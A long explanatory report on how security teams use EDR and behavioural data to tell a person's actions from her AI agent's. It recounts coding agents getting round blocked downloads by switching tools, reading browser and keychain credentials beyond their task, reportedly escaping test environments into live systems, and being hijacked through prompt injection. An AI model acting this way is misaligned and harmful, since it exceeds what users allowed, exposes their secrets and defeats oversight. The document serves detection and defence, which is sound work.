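The first failure is common on machines that rely on Windows' own logging. Windows creates event 4688 only if an administrator has turned on a policy for it. Microsoft's *Audit Process Creation* gave the default for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 as "Not configured", and the online guide *EventID 4688* says the same of later versions, including Windows 11. Recording the full command line requires a second policy. Even with both policies on, the log leaves gaps. Perez, who writes for TrustedSec, gives the example of knowing that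 PowerShell ran but not what it connected to, and recommends adding Sysmon.

A tool that scans periodically can also miss agents that exit between scans. Canale and Soulis's detector, which normally scans once an hour, missed a test agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. An EDR sensor runs continuously and would normally have recorded the agent's start.

In the second failure, the sensor records the process tree, but the analyst doesn't see it. Organisations often search their logs in a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management). They pay to store what they send there, so they tend to send only some of their logs. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, offers sets of Windows events called All, Common, Minimal and Custom. The pseudonymous security writer cyberwarrior76 notes in *The Windows Event IDs That Actually Matter in an Investigation* that Microsoft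 describes the Minimal set as a collection of possible signs of a breach, not a full audit trail. An organisation could therefore have Dana's entire process tree in its EDR service but only her sign-ins and a few alerts in the SIEM. An analyst who searched only the SIEM would find no difference between Louis and his agent, just as Zaitsev said.

The remedy depends on why the record is missing. Turning on a policy or installing a sensor in a virtual machine helps only with future events. If the record exists but nobody forwarded it, the analyst can still fetch it from the EDR service or the laptop until it expires, so both are worth checking before concluding that a process tree stops at PowerShell.

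### CrowdStrike's claims for a longer chain

Zaitsev made a broader claim in another March 2026 interview, TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense*. He argued that EDR already lets defenders "conclusively track all the actions on a runtime system" and block them before they happen. This is a reasonable argument about stopping harmful actions, since a sensor can block the deletion of a folder without identifying who requested it. But it is too strong as a claim about attribution, because in the Gradle example the sensor could track every action correctly and still not show that the agent had requested the build.

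CrowdStrike has since tried to go beyond the process tree with Falcon Guardian, which it announced in September. CrowdStrike (2026) said the product would establish a causal chain from the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls to "every downstream system action". In principle, this could repair several of the breaks described above. For example, if the product records the agent sending git push to the VS Code terminal, it can match that record to the git process that starts a moment later, even though the process tree is the same as when Dana types the command.

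The company's blog post of the same day, *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Defines the Next Generation of AI Security* (CrowdStrike, 2026), was more cautious. It limited the connection between prompts and system activity to "supported agents", which it did not list, and warned that some of the features it discussed were unreleased. Neither announcement reported how often the chain was complete or correct. Two good tests would be a home-made Python agent and a build server that Dana had started before the agent used it.

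CrowdStrike (2026) said that log-based tools "can't tell a rogue agent from the person running it" and, by November, had also announced a feature, due in the fourth quarter, that would learn the usual behaviour of each agent and its owner and flag departures from it. In March, VentureBeat had found no vendor offering a ready-made baseline of this kind. To learn the two patterns separately, however, the software needs a record of which past actions were Dana's and which were the agent's. Where the process tree cannot separate them, the software would need another source, such as the agent's own records, to avoid learning some of the agent's habits as Dana's.

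## Why do harmless agents set off rules written for intruders?

An analyst who traces an action through the process tree to an agent still has to decide whether the action was harmful. To identify harmful actions, EDR tools rely largely on behavioural rules, which experts wrote after studying what intruders do. The rules work well as long as few employees do the same things in a normal week, but coding agents do some of those things routinely.

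Harmless agents set off these rules because they work much like an intruder who has just got into a laptop. Both work through a shell and use the programs already on the machine. The intruder looks for saved passwords that open other systems, and a coding agent needs passwords or tokens whenever a task involves a website or a cloud service. Both start out knowing little about the machine, so they look around and try things that may fail.

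### A week of blocked actions

*When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the British security company Sophos in July 2026, shows this in telemetry from Windows machines over seven days in June. It covers only activity "downstream" of agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Sophos separated blocking rules, which stop an action, from silent rules, which only record a match for analysts to use as context later.

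Credential access made up 56.2 per cent of the blocked activity and execution 28.8 per cent. Another 4.1 per cent fell into Sophos's own category for devices on which a protective mode had blocked programs with a poor reputation. None of the programs Sophos examined in that category appeared malicious. Even a harmless program would have a poor reputation if an agent had just compiled it, since no other machine would have run it, but Sophos doesn't say where these programs came from.

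The silent matches had a different mix, with 38.5 per cent for evasion (hiding from security tools), 34.0 per cent for command and control, and 11.1 per cent for execution. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other processes and writing command lines much as attackers do. All of these percentages are based on unique machines, so one laptop with hundreds of matches doesn't dominate the results.

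The rule that blocked the most credential access, 42.6 per cent of it, protects passwords and login cookies saved in web browsers. Browsers encrypt these with the help of the Data Protection API (DPAPI), a Windows facility that can decrypt data for any program running under the account that encrypted it. Malware often exploits this, so Sophos blocks processes that use DPAPI to decrypt browser credentials. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. A browser automation skill started a chain of helper programs ending in PowerShell, which called DPAPI to decrypt the browser's data. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should have fired.

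In another credential case, which is harder to excuse, Claude Code closed the user's browser processes and ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store. It also listed the entries in Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins. Someone had started the agent with a setting that lets it act without asking permission. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

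In the Codex case, the agent tried at 06:47 to download a Python installer from python.org using certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also download files. Sophos's rule blocked this attempt and a second attempt one second later. Ten minutes later, Codex tried several more variations with certutil, then switched to bitsadmin, a Windows tool for background transfers, which a different rule blocked. Both programs are living-off-the-land tools that intruders use for downloads. Sophos points out that changing tools after a block used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script, which would fail. Changing tools still shows that something is choosing the next step, but it may now be an agent installing Python.

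Cursor's agent set off a persistence rule when it used PowerShell to write a script into the startup folder. Windows runs whatever is in that folder each time the user logs in, and Sophos blocked the write. The script's name suggested that it launched an application called EZConvert. Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose, so calling this case harmless is an assumption.

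### What the percentages leave out

Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents or how many of those had a blocked action, so the 56.2 per cent could describe fifty machines or fifty thousand. A separate report by Sophos (2026) drew on observations from more than 625,000 customers, but that figure doesn't show how many contributed to this one week. The study also doesn't report how many of the matches Sophos investigated or what it concluded about each, so no one can calculate a false-positive rate from it.

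The percentages also depend on which rules Sophos has written. If it has many blocking rules for credentials and few for reading files, most blocked activity will involve credentials even if agents spend most of their time reading files.

The Sophos study also doesn't compare agents with people. Developers install software from the command line, write startup scripts and occasionally look up saved logins, so some of these rules must have fired on developers before agents existed. Sophos says the rules used to fire "almost exclusively" on malicious activity, but it gives no earlier figures. A useful comparison would count the matches for developers doing similar work with and without agents. Since the data comes from one vendor's rules on one operating system, other products may produce quite different results. Sophos calls the study a "first-pass" and says the shift is not yet large.

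Intezer, which sells automated alert triage, has published some of the totals that Sophos left out. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts that Intezer handled. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 per cent, were related to AI. Fishbein classified 94.1 per cent of these as noise and 5.8 per cent as risky but not an attack. The real attacks made up 0.02 per cent, or about 15 alerts, and none was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. Those she describes were phishing e-mails that used the names of AI companies.

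The 94.1 per cent only approximates a false-positive rate for agents, because Fishbein's AI-related alerts also include those phishing e-mails and employees connecting ChatGPT to company accounts. Her figures for single rules are closer to such a rate, with 77 to 99 per cent of alerts harmless among the detections agents set off most. For example, the genuine, validly signed installer for Claude's desktop application triggered an alert for ransomware (malware that locks files for payment) at several customers. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports a similar problem with SentinelOne's EDR product and Google's Antigravity coding agent.

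Severity labels didn't help Intezer much either. One detection at one customer produced 55 per cent of the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. It flagged a Windows file-unpacking program as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines, when a coding agent was setting up a shell environment. Intezer's automated system gave a benign verdict to 79.8 per cent of the AI-related alerts, but Fishbein later classified 94.1 per cent as noise. The gap means the system treated at least 10,000 harmless alerts as suspicious.

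### Cases that reached an investigator

Most alerts never lead to an investigation. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* examines some that did, which the company's analysts investigated for customers of its managed detection and response service. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the analysts tagged 86 cases as involving AI. A case-by-case review by Sophos found that 34 were adversarial, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 only contained an AI-related keyword.

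Excluding the keyword cases, 25 of 59 cases, or about two in five, were false alarms. That is much lower than Intezer's share of noise, probably because an alert has to look serious before it becomes a managed case. The other 34 cases were adversarial, but nearly all of them involved fake AI websites or software that attackers used to infect people who wanted the real thing. Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent carrying out an intrusion with minimal human involvement.

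In one adversarial case, a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, ran on a customer's machine. In another, a plug-in called claude-mem fetched and ran code from a remote repository. In both cases, Sophos could confirm that the malicious code had run, but not whether a person or an agent had started the installation. With the Codex download, by contrast, Sophos knew that an agent had acted and had to judge whether the action was harmful.

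The Sophos review may also miss some attackers who used AI. Sophos (2026) says in its annual report on AI that AI assistance often leaves no trace in telemetry and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can show.

### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

Elastic, which makes search and security software, described a July 2026 case involving a developer's Mac on which Claude Code was already in regular use. It was easy to identify the agent but hard to determine its purpose.

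A laptop normally accepts no connections from the internet. A tunnelling program gets round this by making an outgoing connection to a provider, which supplies a public web address and forwards visitors' traffic back through that connection. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished work to colleagues, while intruders use them to keep access to a machine they have broken into.

On 20 July, Elastic's EDR product flagged tunnel and VPN programs on the Mac as malicious files. Such programs have many legitimate uses, so the alerts alone were weak evidence of an intrusion. The next day, a shell ran a Python script that contacted an outside analytics address, and on 22 July the number of processes started by AI tools jumped.

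The main events came on 23 July, in Claude Code sessions that included settings for skipping approval requests:

1. A shell under Claude Code repeatedly requested the login page of a site at a temporary tunnel address. When the page responded, the shell sent a user name and password, then downloaded a summary and picked out a figure for spending.
2. The session ran cloudflared, a tunnelling program from the internet company Cloudflare, to publish a service running on the laptop. A shell also logged in to a site at a Cloudflare tunnel address.
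3. It installed several LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. These covered the application, its tunnels and a watchdog that ran every minute to check that the site still responded.

Elastic's rule for AI tools that install persistence fired at the last step. Other rules flagged the network connections, but no single rule covered the whole sequence, so analysts had to reconstruct it.

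An analyst could easily read these actions as an attack in which the agent was logging in to someone else's exposed service or opening the laptop to an outsider. The shell kept requesting the login page, much as malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals. The password went to an anonymous address on a free service. The script contained a status message in Cyrillic, which the analyst might take as a hint about who was behind it. The LaunchAgents would have kept the access open after a restart.

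But the same records could also come from a developer who wanted to check a dashboard of advertising costs while away from the laptop. In that case, Claude Code would have put the dashboard online, logged in to test it, and added a watchdog because free tunnels tend to drop. VirusTotal, a service that collects security vendors' verdicts on files and websites, had flagged a tunnel provider's domain. Such providers host both harmless and malicious sites, so the flag doesn't show which explanation is right, and Elastic ruled out neither.

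Claude Code's presence in the process tree couldn't show which explanation was right, because it would appear there whether the developer had asked for a dashboard, a web page had contained a prompt injection, or an intruder had been giving the agent instructions. An investigator would need to know who owned the site, who had connected through the tunnel and what instructions the agent had received, if a copy survived.

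Asking the developer about suspicious activity is less informative than it used to be. Fishbein notes that when the user didn't know about such activity, it usually pointed to an attacker. Now the user may truthfully deny knowing about something their own agent did.

Even if no intruder was involved, the agent had put what looked like a private administration page on the public internet, and the page's password appeared in the recorded command line. Elastic therefore recommends treating such a case as high severity without calling it confirmed malware.

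Elastic also saw two different uses of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. On the Mac with the tunnel, a process read Claude Code's own login token, which is documented behaviour. On another machine, a Cursor session tried to dump the decrypted keychain and filter it for other services' tokens, and Elastic's controls blocked it. A rule that fires whenever an agent's child process touches the keychain would flag both. To tell them apart, the rule has to check which entries the process tried to read.

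### Harmless, hijacked or run by an attacker

The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that the same suspicious actions can come from benign agents, hijacked agents and agents that attackers have run from the start. A benign agent is doing its user's work. A hijacked agent belongs to the user but is following an attacker's instructions, perhaps because of a prompt injection or a malicious add-on.

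Attackers run the same products as ordinary developers. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports Gambit Security's finding that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. According to OODA Loop, another ransomware group ran Cursor's agent against company networks in April and May, and Reuters counted at least seven companies breached. If the attacker installs the agent on a victim's computer, the process tree can look like a developer's. The victim's sensors still record the agent's commands when it runs on the attacker's own machine, but with no agent above them in the process tree.

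Some harmful agents don't fit any of the three descriptions, because an agent can overstep its task without an attacker being involved. Sophos cites OpenAI's test agents, which reportedly escaped a research environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cites three cases in which Anthropic's models crossed from a test into real systems. Existing detections caught the activity in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

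Fishbein describes two smaller examples from ordinary work. One agent needed a single token and wrote every secret in a macOS keychain to a temporary file to get it. Cursor's agent, apparently trying to fix a bug, used a well-known attack method to copy the memory of a running process, which can expose passwords. She found no attacker in either case, but anyone who could read the resulting files might have obtained the secrets.

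### What an exemption would hide

A security team that gets many false alarms about agents will be tempted to exempt the agents it has approved, but then a hijacked agent can take the same actions without setting off an alert. If the team keeps the rules unchanged, analysts spend their time investigating Python installers and may start closing such alerts without reading them.

The evidence for a flood of alerts is mixed so far. AI-related alerts made up less than half a per cent of Intezer's total, and only 5.4 per cent of them, roughly 3,900, reached a human analyst. But the number of AI-related alerts grew nearly eightfold between February and June 2026, and a company with many developers will have far more than its share. Evidence that hijacked agents are slipping past exemptions is weaker still, since neither Sophos nor Intezer reported a confirmed case in its own data. On Fishbein's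 figures, a company that had exempted every agent would have missed no agent-caused compromise, but it could have missed many of the roughly 4,200 alerts about risky use, including the copied keychain.

An exemption needn't cover everything an agent does. The Hacker News suggests limiting it by the parent process, the agent's working folder or the reputation of the download site. Sophos speaks more vaguely of tuning some rules for "known-good agent signatures", which could mean code signatures or familiar patterns of behaviour. Each condition leaves a different gap:

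| Condition for suppressing an alert | False alarms it would remove | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The parent process has an approved agent's name | Most alerts with an agent in the process tree | A hijacked agent, or malware that uses the name |
| The parent also has the publisher's valid signature | Most of the same alerts, if the agent has its own signed program | A hijacked or attacker-run copy of the real agent |
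| The activity stays within the project folder | Many builds and test scripts | Malicious code inside the project |
| The download comes from a reputable site | Codex's attempts to fetch Python | A poisoned package on a reputable site |

Relying on a program's name is dangerous. Among the fake installers in its managed cases, Sophos found a malware loader named claude.exe. Checking the signature would expose that fake, but it would not expose a hijacked agent, because the agent's program file is genuine.

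Rules are safer when their conditions depend on the action rather than the actor. An exemption for downloads from python.org would have let Codex finish its work, and a hijacked agent could not use it to fetch a program from an unknown server. Sophos followed similar logic with a rule it wrote more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell disguised by unusual text formatting. Agents turned out to format their commands similarly, so Sophos refined the rule to reduce false positives.

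Sophos recommends that other rules keep firing, without exemption, on actions that are risky whoever performs them, such as decrypting browser passwords, dumping saved logins, writing to startup folders and trying one built-in download tool after another. The rule for that last action would also flag harmless downloads, like the one in Sophos's own Codex example. To deal with this, Sophos says customers need a policy on what agents may do. If the policy forbids agents to touch browser passwords, the analyst can treat GStack's decryption as a violation without first establishing a motive.

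A company can also keep blocking an action without sending an alert each time. That protects the passwords and gives analysts fewer alerts to review, though some tasks will fail. But an agent may respond to a block by looking for another route, as Codex did, and the rules may not cover that route.

### Rules written for agents

Elastic advises against automatically closing an alert just because Claude or Cursor is in the process tree. It treats the fact that an agent started a process as background information, and saves analysts' attention for outcomes such as exposed passwords, tunnels and persistence. It has also written rules specifically for agents.

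The most elaborate of these is a rule from Elastic (2026), in a November 2026 version. It looks for processes descended from an agent and raises a critical alert only if two or more different detections trace back to the same agent on the same machine, so one odd command is not enough. The rule also ignores nine detections, including the persistence detection that fired in the tunnel case, although those can still raise their own alerts.

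This reduces noise, but it doesn't test whether the agent was hijacked. When Codex switched from certutil to bitsadmin, it set off two different Sophos rules within three seconds. If Elastic had equivalent detections for those tools, the harmless installation of Python would meet the condition for a critical alert. A hijacked agent that took only one harmful action, such as uploading a customer database, might not meet it. The rule also examines only the last nine minutes each time it runs, so it would not connect events spread over several days, like those on the Mac. And it identifies agents mainly by program name, so it would miss most home-made ones.

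Elastic's other rules each concern one type of activity. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* covers agents that open credential files, browser data or the keys used to log in to other machines. According to its guidance, agents can be expected to read project files, but access to credential stores is unusual and worth investigating. Elastic rates the alert as high severity. That distinction is reasonable, though GStack's browser skill shows that a popular add-on may access credential stores regularly. *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables*, a medium-severity rule, is likely to produce more false alarms because coding agents routinely compile programs.

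Two more rules, both from Elastic, detect conditions that make hijacking easier or suggest it has happened. *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* flags unexpected changes to an agent's settings, which an attacker might use to connect the agent to a malicious tool. *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026) fires when someone starts an agent with its approval requests switched off. A prompt injection is more dangerous in that mode because the agent can act on it without anyone's approval.

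Many developers choose that mode because it is faster. Fishbein found that every example Intezer examined was legitimate work, and that agents running this way were the largest single source of false positives. Elastic labels its rule as high-noise and suggests exceptions for particular machines or groups of users. Developers will usually need an exception most, but their laptops also tend to hold the tokens and source code that an attacker would want a hijacked agent to reach.

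## Can speed and manner of use give an agent away?

Dana's two pushes differed in timing as well as in their place in the process tree. Hers came after a gap of four minutes, and the agent's after a gap of two seconds. If agents and people work at recognisably different speeds or in different styles, an investigator could use those differences to tell them apart where the process tree breaks off.

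Agents are likely to differ from people in how fast and in what way they use a computer. A person reads a command's output, thinks, and types the next command key by key, while a coding agent runs the command its model returns, without typing. On a web page, a person moves the pointer across the screen and presses keys at uneven intervals, but an agent can place the pointer directly on a button and fill in a whole field at once. Researchers call a set of such habits a behavioural fingerprint.

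### Seven agents on a test website

The most detailed evidence comes from *FP-Agent*, in which Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) of the University of California, Davis, built a website that recorded visitors' actions. They tested seven browsing agents on it, five of them commercial (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

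A script on the pages collected 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 behavioural features covering typing, scrolling and mouse use. The researchers trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the sessions and tested it on the rest. For each session, it had to identify the user as a human or one of the seven agents. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false ones and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 with the browser features alone, 0.999 with the behavioural features, and 1 with both.

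The agents behaved in obviously different ways from people. None of them moved the pointer between clicks, so it jumped from one target to the next. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. The three remaining agents pressed keys with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds. People typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

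These habits come from the agents' software, and some are easy to change. When the forum task required agents to type instead of paste, Claude switched to keystrokes. Anyone running Browser Use can change its typing speed, which is set in its public source code.

The near-perfect scores also depended on familiar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of the errors may have come from mistaking one agent for another, which would matter less to an investigator who only wanted to know whether a person had acted. But the test included only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546, and a classifier that makes no mistakes in that many sessions could still have a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent.

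The researchers also tried the free version of Cloudflare's bot management. It fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself to Cloudflare, while FP-Agent recognised all seven agents. The comparison was uneven, because FP-Agent had been trained on these agents and Cloudflare's free controls are mainly for AI crawlers and assistants that fetch pages. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes another Cloudflare system, Precursor, which analyses behaviour throughout a session, but the Davis test did not include it.

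Xu and Li ran a smaller study in which twelve people, six ordinary bots and three agent set-ups made 720 visits to shopping pages. Their classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy on tasks that were not in the training data. This is encouraging, though all the tasks involved shopping.

### Detecting the automation tool

An agent pauses while its model works out the next step, but a detector may not need this clue to identify it. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a tool that lets programs control a browser. Their classifier caught every agent session without needing any of the four features they had designed to capture long pauses followed by bursts of activity.

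The useful signal came from Playwright, which does not produce the stream of pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse does. The classifier even caught all 524 sessions in which the agent replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. But a Playwright script with no language model might leave the same traces. The study could not check this because its ordinary bots were synthetic data, not recordings of real scripts.

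An agent that sends its clicks through the operating system might leave none of those traces. Choudhary and colleagues excluded that method from their tests, but many computer-use agents use it to operate programs such as Excel. Their result is therefore little help in determining who corrected the figures in Dana's spreadsheet.

### From the website to the laptop

A website can record pointer and key events on its own pages, but EDR normally records neither. Dana's employer could add a recording script to its own payroll site, but not to the outside sites she uses.

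Websites can also compare thousands of visitors. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes a consumer agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser on a telecoms company's site. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but about 98 per cent of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours. The agent's operator had apparently updated all its browsers at once, though the update would look normal on any single laptop.

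For coding agents, the sensor mainly provides the text of each command and its start time. No published study appears to have compared agents and people doing the same work at a shell under controlled conditions. In the closest experiment, reported in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up decoy servers to attract attackers. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

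Most of the ordinary attack bots that reached the servers were as fast as agents, so speed could help rule out a person but could not distinguish an agent from a script. Reworr and Volkov therefore planted instructions that a language model might follow but a script would ignore. One visitor followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers suspected this was a person but could not rule out a slow agent.

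Canale and Soulis illustrate the problem with scripts using a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves exactly like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. In their tests, two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin.

They accept that real agents may differ from real scripts in finer ways, such as starting a command as soon as the model's reply ends, but they left testing this to future work. Standard connection events would be poorly suited to such a test, because they record when a connection opens, and an agent may receive many replies over the same connection.

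People also change an agent's timing. If Dana approves each command before it runs, the gaps between commands include the time she spends reading. Her own commands may run at machine speed if she pastes in ten at once. She may also be typing in one window while the agent works in another. The web studies classified whole sessions as human or agent, but an investigator at Dana's company would need to classify each command.

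Extreme speed is still a useful clue. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the AI company Resemble AI, points out that an employee doesn't read 400 e-mails in two minutes at 3 a.m. Such speed is good evidence that a person isn't reading the e-mails, but an ordinary mail program could download them that fast.

The wording of commands may be another clue. A machine learning engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggested that agents may favour particular domain names or leave misplaced emojis in system health checks. EDR records command lines, so researchers could test this idea on endpoints. A software engineer interviewed for the same paper called the search for technical differences "futile" and recommended monitoring agents the same way as people. Such monitoring might catch a harmful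 push, but it wouldn't show Dana's employer whether she was responsible.

### Recording the keyboard

An employer could install software to record the missing input. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) studied a related problem, malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands. An attacker can easily evade rules that flag only very fast typing by slowing the device down, so the researchers trained classifiers on how long each key stayed down and how long it took to press the next one. Simple classifiers could distinguish people's typing from the artificial patterns tested, but the study involved no AI agents or physical devices.

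Recording every key would also capture passwords and private messages. Lotto and colleagues propose calculating the timings on the computer itself and immediately discarding the record of which keys the person pressed. Some privacy risk remains, because security systems already use typing rhythm to recognise individuals. An employer that kept the timings might be able to work out which employee had been typing.

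Such a system would monitor everyone's typing to find a few agents, and it would miss most coding agents, whose commands don't pass through the keyboard. A less intrusive system might record only whether anyone had pressed a key in the minute before a command. That could show that Dana had not just typed git push, but one of her own scripts, rather than an agent, might have run it.

Analysing encrypted network traffic raises similar concerns. Canale and Soulis cite research that identified which agent produced a stream of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. But they also cite work that inferred the topics of people's prompts from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

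### When most actions are human

Even when a detector is accurate, most of the actions it attributes to agents can be people's if agents perform only a small share of the total. Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of agents' actions and mistakes 1 per cent of people's actions for an agent's. The table shows how it would classify 100,000 actions at two companies. All the figures are invented for illustration.

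| | Agents perform 1% of actions | Agents perform 50% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions correctly flagged | 950 | 47,500 |
| Human actions wrongly flagged | 990 | 500 |
| Agent actions missed | 50 | 2,500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 51% | 1% |

At the first company, a flagged action is slightly more likely to be a person's than an agent's, even though the detector is wrong about only one human action in a hundred. At the second, nearly every flag is correct, but the detector attributes 2,500 agent actions to people. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how much work agents do on a machine before relying on the detector. If the process tree shows that no agent ran that day, a flag based on speed alone is probably wrong.

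Agents were extremely rare on the decoy servers, where Reworr and Volkov recorded about 8.13 million interactions and found only eight potential agents. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 interactions would have added about 81 false detections. The Davis study instead had far more agent sessions (7,000) than human ones (546), so its scores don't show how many false attributions a typical office would get.

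### What is normal for an agent?

Security teams could also build a baseline of each agent's normal activity. VentureBeat recommends listing the data stores and programming interfaces each agent may use, the actions it may take and the times it may work, then writing rules to detect anything else. For Dana's coding agent, the list might include her project folder, its test programs, GitHub and the model provider's servers, but only while she is logged in. If the agent queried the payroll database at 3 a.m., it would trigger several of these rules.

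Such a list describes what an agent is allowed to do. Software can instead learn a baseline from what the agent usually does, which takes less work but may treat repeated bad behavior as normal. If GStack's browser skill decrypted saved passwords every day, a learned baseline might stop flagging it, but a list of permitted actions would still flag it unless the list included password access.

A baseline for the agent alone can reveal unusual behaviour, but it cannot show whether Dana or the agent ran a command. Separate baselines for Dana and the agent would help only where their habits differ, and both run tests and push code. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says an attacker working through an agent may also look much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises checking what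 happened before and after the suspicious access.

In March 2026, VentureBeat found no ready-made baseline among the features that vendors had announced around the RSA Conference, a large industry event. CrowdStrike has since announced one.

Learned baselines will need regular updates, because a new version of an agent may behave differently. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the Davis study, probably because OpenAI had changed the software. Examples of human work can also include work by agents. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of code written by agents, notes that 5 per cent of the supposedly human code submissions in the AIDev research collection contained agent identifiers.

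## How well can existing endpoint data attribute an action?

No single field in an endpoint record reliably distinguishes Dana's actions from her agent's, but several weak clues together might. In May 2026, the consultancy Security Risk Advisors (SRA) published a method that combines such clues into a score. It covers Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and uses only data that Microsoft Defender already collects.

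SRA gives two main reasons for starting with EDR. First, most mature security teams already have it and know how to search it, whereas a separate log for every AI tool would add a new format and a new storage bill. Second, EDR is an "independent witness", in SRA's words. An agent vendor's log comes from the product under investigation, so a fault in the product may also affect the log.

Defender's independence is a good reason to believe its record that a file changed at 14:04, but it helps less in deciding who changed the file. The method recognises Cowork by program names, company names and command-line text, all of which Anthropic chooses and can change. Even an independent sensor can't show who clicked if it doesn't record mouse clicks.

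Chris Corde, chief product officer of the EDR vendor SentinelOne, is more pessimistic. He said of activity inside agent platforms that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). His company sells a product for this problem. The two positions are mostly compatible, because Corde was describing activity inside the agent's software, while SRA scores the effects on the computer.

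### How the score works

Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) sets out the method as six queries for Defender's search tool. One query finds "seeds", processes that almost certainly belong to Cowork. Another follows each seed's process tree down three levels. Three more queries score file events, process starts and network connections, and the last merges the results into a timeline. Each event gains points for signs of an agent and loses points for signs of routine background activity, and the final score is kept between 0 and 100.

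| Kind of evidence | Main signals and points |
|---|---|
| Process | Program named claude.exe, 35; company name Anthropic, 30; Claude's usual install folder, 15; text typical of Cowork on the command line, 10 to 35 |
| Distance from a seed | The seed itself, 40; its child, 25; grandchild, 15; great-grandchild, 8 |
| Time from a seed | Within 5 minutes, 20; within 15 minutes, 12; within 45 minutes, 5 |
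| Shared files and session | A file that Claude read or edited in the past 30 minutes, 25; same account and Windows session as an active Claude session, 15; a folder that the seed's command line opened to Claude, 15 |
| Network | Connection to an AI vendor, 35; one process handling both the file and a connection, 20 |
| Suspicious PowerShell | Encoded command, 30; hidden window, 15 |
| Noise | Known background program, −60; system session, −50; routine telemetry traffic, −20 |

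The score then places the event in one of five classes. Each comes with advice on how far to trust it.

| Class | Score | Meaning | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI, local | 90–100 | The agent's own process, or an obvious part of it, acted | Alert or label automatically |
| Direct AI, network | 80–100 | An AI process contacted an AI vendor or Microsoft 365 | Alert or label automatically |
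| AI-mediated | 50–79 | An ordinary program acted on a file Claude had recently touched | Show during investigations, without an alert |
| Weak / review | 30–49 | Some signals, but too few to attribute the event | Keep for tuning the queries |
| Background | Below 30 | Updaters and other routine activity | Hide |

The consultancy chose the point values so that obvious cases score highest and coincidences score lower. It does not report deriving the values from cases where it knew who had acted.

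### Four events

Suppose Cowork reads a report on Dana's laptop at 14:00. The table shows the score for the agent's own process and for three possible edits to the report in Word. In each case, the read is the nearest seed activity in time, and no other signals apply.

| Event | Points | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.exe acts, from its usual folder | 35 + 30 + 15 + 40 = 120 | 100 | Direct AI, local |
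| The agent edits the report in Word at 14:04 | 25 + 15 + 20 | 60 | AI-mediated |
| The agent edits the report in Word at 14:20 | 25 + 15 + 5 | 45 | Weak / review |
| Dana edits the report in Word at 14:04 | 25 + 15 + 20 | 60 | AI-mediated |

The agent's own process is easy to attribute, with 20 points to spare. The genuine claude.exe carries Anthropic's signature, but the published scoring doesn't check it. Instead, it gives 30 points for the company name in the file's version information, which is easy to fake. The malware loader named claude.exe that Sophos found would score 35 points for its name, 65 if its author had also entered "Anthropic" as the company, and 100 if the query then accepted it as a seed. Requiring a valid signature would close this gap. Even for the real program, a score of 100 doesn't show whether Dana asked for the action.

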